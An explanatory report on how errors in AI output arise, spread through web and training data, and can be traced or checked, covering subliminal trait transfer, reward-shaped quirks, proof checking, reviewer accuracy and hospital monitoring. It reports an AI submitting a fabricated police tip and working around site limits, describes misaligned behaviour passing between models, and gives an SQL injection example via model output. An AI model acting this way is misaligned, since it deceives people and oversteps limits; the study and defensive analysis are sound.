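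In April 2026, Nature reported on an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg. She made up an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake preprints about it in 2024. Chatbots soon described the condition as real, and the medical journal Cureus published a paper that cited one of the preprints, then later retracted the paper.

The experiment shows that chatbots and a published paper can both pick up a made-up condition, but not that any model learned it in training. The first chatbot answers came within weeks, which is too soon for most training schedules and suggests that the chatbots found the pages through search. Thunström also planted the falsehood on purpose, so the case gives little evidence of how often accidental errors spread this far.

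Invented references also spread through ordinary citation. Andrew Heiss, a researcher at Georgia State University, told Rolling Stone in December 2025 that he had found nonexistent papers listed on Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. A student who checks an invented reference there may therefore find an entry, take it as confirmation and cite the reference again. This is good evidence that invented references are published and copied, but it is still unknown whether later models learned particular ones from those papers or invented similar ones again.

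### Goblins in OpenAI's training data

OpenAI has described a loop in its own training process that spread a habit of speech rather than a falsehood. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional playful personality that produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Nerdy's responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

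The habit began in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model generates answers and training favours those that score well. OpenAI had designed one score to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, this score was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. OpenAI used the score only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion.

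Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. If those answers mention goblins, training on them could strengthen the habit by reinforcing goblins as a normal part of a good answer. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

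This is the clearest evidence of a model's own quirk returning in training data, because OpenAI could inspect the data. The size of the reuse's effect is unknown, since OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without those examples. The company removed the score that favoured the creatures and filtered the words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent, Codex. Engineers can search for an odd word once they have noticed it, but an error such as a wrong dose is harder to find because it looks much like correct text.

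### Traits that pass through filtered data

Some traits can spread through data that never mentions them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal.
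2. The teacher continued 30,000 sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removed every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers. A control student learned from numbers written by a model with no favourite animal.
5. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

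The replication confirmed that students can pick up the teacher's preference. The researchers also tested preferences for politicians. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher was told to favour Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Cloud and colleagues had also found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in this way, and that traits could pass through program code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

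The effect was uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, and a simplified version of it goes like this. Suppose the student has the original parameters and the teacher's differ from them by a small amount d. Let J describe how a change in the parameters affects the model's output on number sequences. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJd. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product of the step and d:

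d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This is never negative, so learning to write the teacher's numbers tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Those parameters also affect answers about animals. If the two models start from unrelated parameters, d includes every difference between them, and the argument no longer applies specifically to the trait.

A shared starting point helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

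| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model's parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In their best result for wolves with Qwen's standard instructions, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9%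 without them. The original model did so in 8.9%.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the effect without LoRA, using a stronger method of biasing the teacher, and so did Tang and colleagues, using a model of 160 million parameters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the results. It found that the effect is usually absent when training can change all the parameters freely, but can become strong when LoRA or a penalty limits the changes. Adding more data also strengthened the effect.

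None of these experiments shows that a model picks up hidden traits from ordinary web data. In the basic experiment, all the student's training data came from one biased teacher, whereas the web mixes text from many models and people. The results are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related one, as developers often do.

They also show why a record of origin can help when checking the content is not enough. A simple classifier in the replication could barely distinguish the biased teacher's numbers from the control numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the training data often failed to stop a trait from spreading. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared filtered data with clean text to identify the topic of a hidden bias.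 On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not. A developer with records of origin could also find and remove everything written by a model that later proved faulty.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The more machine-written text there is online, the more chances an error has to return through training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

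| Type of page | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Such estimates depend on detectors that make mistakes. If a detector finds a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share p follows from the flagged share F:

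p = (F − f) / (s − f)

The marketing firm Graphite used a detector called Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Suppose a detector with that error rate flags 20% of pages. The true share of machine-written pages is about 21% if the detector catches 80% of them, and about 34% if it catches only half.

Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false alarms and missed machine text. They estimated the false-alarm rate from pages collected before 2022, when almost no pages were machine-written, and the miss rate from samples of known origin. One of their two detectors found only 15% of machine text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. Their range of 22.9% to 24.4% reflects uncertainty about these error rates, but it may still be too narrow if the test samples differ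 from the machine text now on the web.

A second study, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026), found a much lower share. It used Open Pangram, one of the detectors Visokay and colleagues used, on English pages from the same archive. It found signs of machine writing or substantial editing on one page in ten in July 2026, as Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports. Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, without adjusting for its errors. For those errors alone to explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the other study's 33% for English-only pages, the detector would have to miss about 70% of machine text, even if it raised no false alarms. The two studies therefore probably also differ in how much machine editing they require to count a page.

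Pew Research Center found signs of machine writing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The share across all pages is lower because older human-written pages are still online. A developer who collects only recent pages will therefore get a higher share of machine text than one who also keeps old collections.

### From the web to a training set

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes the usual steps. Software extracts the text, drops pages that are very short or in unwanted languages, and removes exact and near duplicates. A classifier then often picks out text that looks well written. For GPT-3, such filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 1%.

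Removing duplicates from training data reduces the influence of an error that many sites have copied word for word, but it does little when twenty different papers contain the same false phrase. Filtering for good writing may even favour machine text, since chatbots usually write fluently.

Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with computer-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) checked whether pages from one such maze had reached FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl. Two crawls had captured 36 pages from the maze, and one of the 36 appeared among the more than 443 million documents searched in the part of FineWeb covering those crawls. Its text included the words "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

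The filters removed nearly all of this nonsense, but they assessed the surviving page on its form rather than its meaning. A fluent page with a wrong dose would presumably be more likely to pass. The 24% estimate is a share of pages, so the share of machine text in any particular training set could be higher or lower.

### Finding where an error came from

Dated web archives are often the best place to start tracing an error. Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web since 2008, so a researcher can look for the earliest one containing a false statement. If the statement appears in a 2019 snapshot, it did not originate with a chatbot. However, the archive is incomplete, so the earliest copy in it may not be the original.

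Errors can be traced more closely when the training set is public. The nonsense page in FineWeb had a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which let the researchers confirm that both came from the same download. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that starts with an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds word-for-word matches in the training data.

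A text match in the training data shows where a model could have learned a statement, but the same statement may appear elsewhere in different words. To prove that certain pages caused an error, a developer would have to retrain the model without them, which is too expensive for most large models. Researchers can run this test on smaller models.

Records of where data came from are often poor even when the data is public. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audited more than 1,800 text data sets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Licences have legal consequences, so data compilers who lose track of them are unlikely to have kept good records of which model wrote which passage.

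Without records, a developer can try to detect machine text and remove it. Suppose 240 of the 1,000 pages in a collection are machine-written, and a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 4.2% of the human pages. Removing every flagged page cuts the machine-written share from 24% to about 6% (48 of the remaining 776 pages), but also removes 32 human pages. Detection is also based on style rather than accuracy, so it would remove an accurate page that someone had polished with a chatbot and keep a human-written page that repeated a chatbot's wrong dose.

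Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections instead of single pages. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then compares these measurements, f, with their average μ and covariance Σ in text from before chatbots:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

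The score s is a collection's distance from ordinary human text, adjusted for how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements vary together. A developer investigates any collection that scores higher than nearly all clean samples.

The scores ranked collections roughly by how much machine text they contained, even when that text came from a model family the researchers had held out. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but Myakala and colleagues largely corrected this with a separate set of clean samples. Their tests were small, and machine text did not reduce accuracy in them, so they could not show that removing it helps. A high score also does not identify which statements are false.

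### Google's watermark of 2011

Watermarks can help a company recognise its own output, and Google researchers proposed this use long before ChatGPT. Statistical translation systems learned from pairs of web pages that appeared to be translations of each other. If Google Translate had produced one page of a pair, the system could learn to repeat its own mistakes. BIML later reported this loop, partly as rumour.

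Ashish Venugopal, Jakob Uszkoreit and colleagues described a remedy in "Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction with an application in Statistical Machine Translation" (2011). A translation system usually finds several good translations of a sentence. They used a hash to convert each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s, and had the system choose candidates with more 1s if they were nearly as good as the best. Ordinary text has about as many 0s as 1s, so a collection with too many 1s probably came from the system. They reported that the method found most of the marked translations with little loss of quality, and still worked after small edits.

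The paper shows that Google's researchers took the loop seriously, but it does not show that Google Translate had trained on its own output or that the company used the watermark in its public service.

The same approach could work for chatbots. Anthropic could look for Claude's watermark in a new web collection before training on it, but it would need OpenAI's help to look for ChatGPT's. The limits of text watermarks would still apply, so a single sentence with a wrong dose would get through.

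### What companies must disclose

The EU and California require companies to publish some information about training data. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

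In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies report their main data sets, the period in which they collected web pages, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, while small ones can list fewer. Companies also report whether they trained on synthetic data and which models produced it.

These answers could help with subliminal learning, because they may reveal that one model learned from another. They are less useful for tracing a false statement. A list of domains does not identify individual pages, and it omits about nine-tenths of the domains. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text is most common on the least central sites, which typically have few pages, so the list will miss many of the sites most likely to contain it.

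California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a general description of their data sets, including the sources or owners, when they collected the data and whether they used synthetic data generation. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022.

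Neither law requires a company to estimate how much machine text it collected by accident, keep a public record of each document or let outsiders search the data. A researcher who suspects that a commercial model learned a wrong dose from a particular website can sometimes confirm from these summaries that the company collected text from that site, but only the company can check whether that text included the page with the dose.

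## Can checking the content replace knowing its origin?

Companies rarely disclose enough for an outsider to trace an error to its source, so a receiver often has only the answer to check. Checking the answer can be enough in mathematics, because a machine-checked proof holds regardless of who sent it, provided someone confirms that it proves the intended statement. Tests of code, however, cover only part of what a program does. Reviewers miss many errors in factual, medical and legal prose. Software checks that stop dangerous commands let plausible falsehoods through.

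### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that PSI's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.

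The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term. A variable's influence measures how much flipping it changes the polynomial's value on average. The conjecture states that if the values vary by more than a fixed amount, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by some power of d, however many variables there are. PSI proved this with a bound of about 1/d⁶.

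If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input variables of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, substitute its value, and repeat until no remaining variable matters much. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes. For most inputs, the number of reads this takes grows only as a power of T, so the quantum algorithm has no exponential advantage in reads.

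Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood its proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gave two reasons to believe the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have read and understood it. In 2019 he had written about an earlier attempt that turned out to contain a mistake. Such mistakes are hard to spot in ordinary mathematical prose. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that a language model, unlike a colleague, risks no reputation by being wrong, and that models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler. Lean's kernel does not accept a proof as complete if it has such gaps.

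If someone had changed a line of the proof on its way to a mathematician, the kernel would have either rejected the file or accepted it as a different valid proof of the same statement.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

This protection fails if someone changes the statement as well as the proof. The file could then pass every check while proving an easier statement under the same name, so a careful receiver compares the statement in the file with their own copy of the original.

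A statement can also be wrong without any tampering. The values in the conjecture lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 1/4. If the person writing it in Lean mistakenly required a variance of at least 1/2, no polynomial would meet the condition. Any claim about "all such polynomials" would then be true, and the kernel would correctly accept a short proof that has no bearing on quantum computers. One safeguard is to prove in Lean that at least one polynomial meets the conditions.

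Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that PSI, in its published files, leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. AI models wrote the statements, the Lean code and the first draft of the paper. David Turturean of PSI reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it. One theorem also depends on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized in Lean.

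Jason Rute advised on a Lean discussion forum that every axiom (a claim the proof takes for granted) makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute (2025) also warned of AI-written proofs that exploit quirks of Lean, for example by placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem, though he said such cases had been rare.

A correct theorem can still be misreported. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions on random inputs and does not affect Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers.

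### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 its developers fixed two serious bugs in it within a week. Either bug could let an attacker "prove" a false statement, from which any theorem follows. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to hide a malicious program in the Lean file and run it in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, was not affected.

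Ramana Kumar discovered the second bug, which worked even against comparator. The kernel failed to check part of certain nested definitions. Nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, did not have this bug. But Lean reports that Kumar showed how one file could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed.

Two checkers protect better against accidents than against attackers. Independent programs are unlikely to make the same accidental mistake on the same proof, but an attacker can look for one bug in each and combine them. Slides from Lean (2026) list at least four kernels and include an open invitation to submit others, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* uses Lean to verify a checker for Lean, work that has already uncovered one soundness bug.

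A tick on the screen of a proof assistant such as Lean is weaker evidence than a separate check by its kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits produced a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings, and Trail of Bits stresses that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

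None of this gives much reason to doubt the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Two independent implementations of Lean checked it, and researchers at MIT and Stanford understood it well enough to write their own explanation. A mathematician who gets a file from an unknown sender has more reason to be careful, because the file may contain code meant to make the checker accept an invalid proof.

### Proofs and tests of code

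A proof about a program covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (posted on the forum Hacker News by bumbledraven, 2026) describes two bugs in a program with a Lean proof of correctness. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no requirement in the specification ruled out. The other was in the C++ software that Lean programs run on, which the proof assumed to be correct.

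Most code is checked only by tests, which sample a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

Passing a sample of tests is still evidence that a program rarely fails on ordinary inputs. If it fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 passes, a failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

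This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate tampering. An attacker can make the code misbehave on a single 64-bit input, and a million random tests would have less than one chance in a trillion of hitting it. Tests are good at catching a model's ordinary mistakes but poor at catching tampering by someone who has thought about what the tests will miss, as the router experiments by Luo and colleagues showed.

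### How well people and models catch errors in prose

Researchers usually measure reviewers by planting errors in a text and counting how many the reviewers find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because some found errors that others missed. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged many correct passages.

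All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is a serious gap in detecting tampering, because a router could remove the sentence "do not take this with blood thinners" from a chatbot's answer and the remaining text might still be entirely accurate. A reviewer would have to notice that something was missing, whereas checking the provider's signature on the whole answer would reveal that it had been changed.

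The share of errors caught depends heavily on the reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught under 3% of the errors, even in that field. On astrophysics, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 40.7%, the best single general-purpose model about 62%, and a system called Skepthical about 71%. The strongest systems caught 57 to 73% of the subtlest errors.

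Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into papers, then asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, which could make them easier to spot. The AI reviewers tested on the inserted contradictions still did poorly.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) includes a small comparison using naturally occurring errors. A human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. Two of the models found one of the four, a miscalculated percentage, and no model found the others, which included two wrongly drawn diagrams. But three models each found one to three errors that the human had missed. The numbers are too small to rank the human against the models,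 though the results suggest using both.

People do worse when an AI has already suggested an answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and disputed 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. Even when they noticed an error, they rarely revised their own ratings.

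Medicine has stronger evidence of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The result shows that a trained person may let most wrong answers through even when reading every one, but it does not predict accuracy in a real clinic, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate.

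Asking the model to explain its answers is not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to the machine as its answers become harder to verify.

### Checks that cost more than the answer

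Some facts in prose are easy to look up. A nurse can compare a chatbot's dose with the hospital's drug reference, and a lawyer can search a court database for a cited case. Judge Castel fined lawyers over a 2023 brief that cited invented cases, which such a search would have exposed.

Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it. The brief may also leave out a later ruling that went the other way, and checking every citation in the brief would not reveal the omission. Finding the missing ruling means repeating much of the research that the model was supposed to save.

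An automatic limit on doses has a similar weakness. If the permitted range for a drug is 2 to 10 milligrams, software will reject a change from 5 to 50 but accept one from 5 to 10, even though 10 may be too much for a frail patient. To do better, the software would need data on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines.

An answer's references may be part of the deception. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, describes attackers who use prompts to manipulate links, citations and document details so that an answer looks trustworthy. The reader has to open the cited source, preferably by finding it independently instead of following the link, and confirm that it supports the claim.

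### OWASP's rule, applied to a database

Software can check the form of an answer much more easily than its truth. Under OWASP's rule on improper output handling, an application must treat the model like any other user and validate its output before passing it on. OWASP lists overreliance on a model's accuracy as a separate risk.

Take a hospital chatbot that looks up maximum doses. A nurse asks about hydroxyzine, a drug for itching and anxiety. The model extracts the drug's name, and the application pastes it into a query written in SQL, a common database language:

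`SELECT max_dose FROM drugs WHERE name = 'hydroxyzine'`

A router, or a hostile instruction in a document the model has read, could change the model's output to `hydroxyzine'; DELETE FROM drugs; --`. The quotation mark ends the name early, the semicolon starts a new command, and the two dashes make the database ignore whatever follows. A database that accepts several commands at once would return the dose and then empty the table.

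A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends the database a fixed command with a blank:

`SELECT max_dose FROM drugs WHERE name = ?`

It then sends the model's output separately, and the database treats all of it as a name. No drug is called "hydroxyzine'; DELETE FROM drugs; --", so the search finds nothing and the table is safe.

Parameters cannot help if the model writes the whole query, because the model also chooses the command. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks such a system to delete every table. Permissions have to limit the damage instead. The hospital can give the chatbot a database account that can read the drug table but cannot change anything or open patient records, so the database refuses the deletion whoever requested it.

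| Output that reaches the application | Fixed query with a parameter | Model writes the query, account can only read the drug table |
|---|---|---|
| A command to delete the drug table | Harmless, treated as a name | Refused |
| A request for patients' records | Harmless, treated as a name | Refused |
| The name of a different drug, hydralazine | Accepted | Accepted |
| The right query, then a wrong dose in the reply | Accepted | Accepted |

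Hydralazine is a blood-pressure drug whose name people easily confuse with hydroxyzine. A request for it is short and well formed, and nurses make such requests every day. The database returns a genuine dose for the wrong drug. The application could show the drug's name and use, taken directly from the database, in large type beside the dose, so that the nurse has a chance to notice the mistake.

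These safeguards support the content-first view for commands. They work because the hospital can list in advance what the chatbot may do, just as a policy gate lists which packages an agent may install. The same method can't check whether statements are true, because nobody can write a comparable list of true sentences.

### Monitoring after release

Some wrong answers will get through, so an organisation also needs to notice them later. OWASP recommends logging and monitoring for unusual patterns in output but gives little detail. In the hospital's case, a useful log would record

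- the nurse's question, the documents the model read and the answer the nurse saw
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the application, with the route the request took
- every database query, with the database's actual response
- any later correction by a nurse, pharmacist or doctor.

Without version numbers in its log, the hospital could see that answers got worse on a Tuesday but not that the provider had changed the model on Monday. The log contains sensitive information, so the hospital has to restrict access to it and delete entries after a set time.

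The hospital can also send known-answer probes, which are questions whose answers its pharmacists have confirmed. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 did in early August 2025. If the hospital sends a hundred probes a day, there is a 55% chance each day that the fault affects at least one of them (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), and the answer to that probe may still be correct. Like model audits, probes work best when they resemble ordinary questions.

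A drift alarm watches for a change in some routine measurement. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and staff normally correct 2% of them, or about 20. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

An alarm set at 34 corrections a day, about three standard deviations above the normal 20, would go off by chance roughly once a year. If the error rate doubled and staff kept correcting the same share of errors, the alarm would go off on about 85% of days. If someone altered one dose a day, the alarm would be useless because the expected count would rise to at most 21.

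Reviewing a random sample of answers can catch errors that nobody has complained about, but it catches few. If a pharmacist reviews 5% of answers and spots 44% of the errors in them, the rate among the *EduPanel* experts, each error has a 2.2% chance of being caught. On average, about 45 errors would occur before the pharmacist caught one. Reviewing every answer about high-risk drugs and a small sample of the rest would make better use of the pharmacist's time.

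When monitoring finds a fault, the hospital can return to an earlier version that worked, provided it kept the old prompt and software and the provider still offers the old model. Going back stops new errors but does not undo a dose that a patient has already taken, so staff also need the log to find everyone who received an answer from the faulty version.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

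Human reviewers have the same problem with rare errors as command screens and watermark detectors. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 answers, catch 44% of the wrong ones and wrongly dispute 10% of the correct ones. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of alarms that are genuine is

0.44π / (0.44π + 0.10(1 − π))

| Wrong answers among 10,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
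|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 880 | 800 | 52% |
| 500 | 220 | 950 | 19% |
| 100 | 44 | 990 | 4% |
| 10 | About 4 | 999 | 0.4% |

With 100 wrong answers, staff would have to investigate 1,034 alarms to find 44 errors, and would miss the other 56. At a minute per alarm, this would take about 17 hours. The *EduPanel* rates come from ratings of teaching videos, and pharmacists checking doses might do much better. But if their false-alarm rate stays fixed as the model improves, each alarm becomes less likely to point to a real error.

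Having a second person review every flagged answer has limited benefit. If that reviewer has the same error rates and judges independently, they confirm 19 of the 44 genuine errors and 99 of the 990 false alarms. Most confirmed alarms are still false, and the two reviewers together have caught only 19% of all the errors. Looking up each flagged dose in the drug reference would work better, because it could show whether the dose is correct and clear nearly all the false alarms. Where no such reference exists, as with many legal judgements, reviewers have only their own opinions to rely on.

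### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Even a company that searches its models' records closely can detect problems late. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude submitted a form stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page did not describe a suspect.

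Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam, so no investigator had seen it. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* adds that people normally review tips before detectives act on them, although a plausible tip might have passed that review.

Anthropic had been looking for problems during those weeks. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the company began reviewing records of its models' activity in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and only later adding tests on live websites. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 records missed some in which Claude had internet access. A later scan covered roughly 481 million records and flagged 9.2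 million for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

If the second stage had wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, it would have raised about 9,200 false alarms alongside four real incidents. A search for break-ins would also probably miss a polite message in a public form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four groups, including submitting sensitive forms and working around limits on data access, and describes the harm as minimal. Claude's instructions for the example tasks prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In a separate test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it still submitted forms several times because it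 expected another confirmation page. A software block on submissions, like the hospital's read-only account, would not have depended on Claude understanding or following the instruction.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work reliably. Search Engine Journal reports that new measures blocked every known case in Anthropic's tests. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the measures after seeing those cases, so the result does not show how many new kinds of mistake they would catch.

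The police also objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". Checking the content of a witness statement cannot replace knowing its origin, because the statement is evidence only if there was a witness, and a detective cannot establish that from the wording. The form allowed anonymous tips, and Claude left the name and contact details blank, so the police had nobody to call back. A record of origin naming Claude as the author would have let them discard the tip immediately.

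## What is required before output is used for more than entertainment?

In practice, very little is required. People and companies act on model output every day without proof of which model wrote it or whether anyone changed it before it reached them. Providers disclaim responsibility in their terms, courts have mostly held whoever used the output responsible, and the EU has postponed its strictest duties until December 2027. What people should require depends on how they plan to use the output.

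### A prediction and a standard

The claim that models must be trustworthy before anyone uses them for more than entertainment could mean that people will hold back until they have good reason to rely on a model, or that they should. Evidence that people don't hold back would refute the prediction but not the standard.

The prediction has failed, although some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That is serious use, but the model is Anthropic's own, and the company's engineers can test and review the code. The figure shows that people will rely heavily on output they can check.

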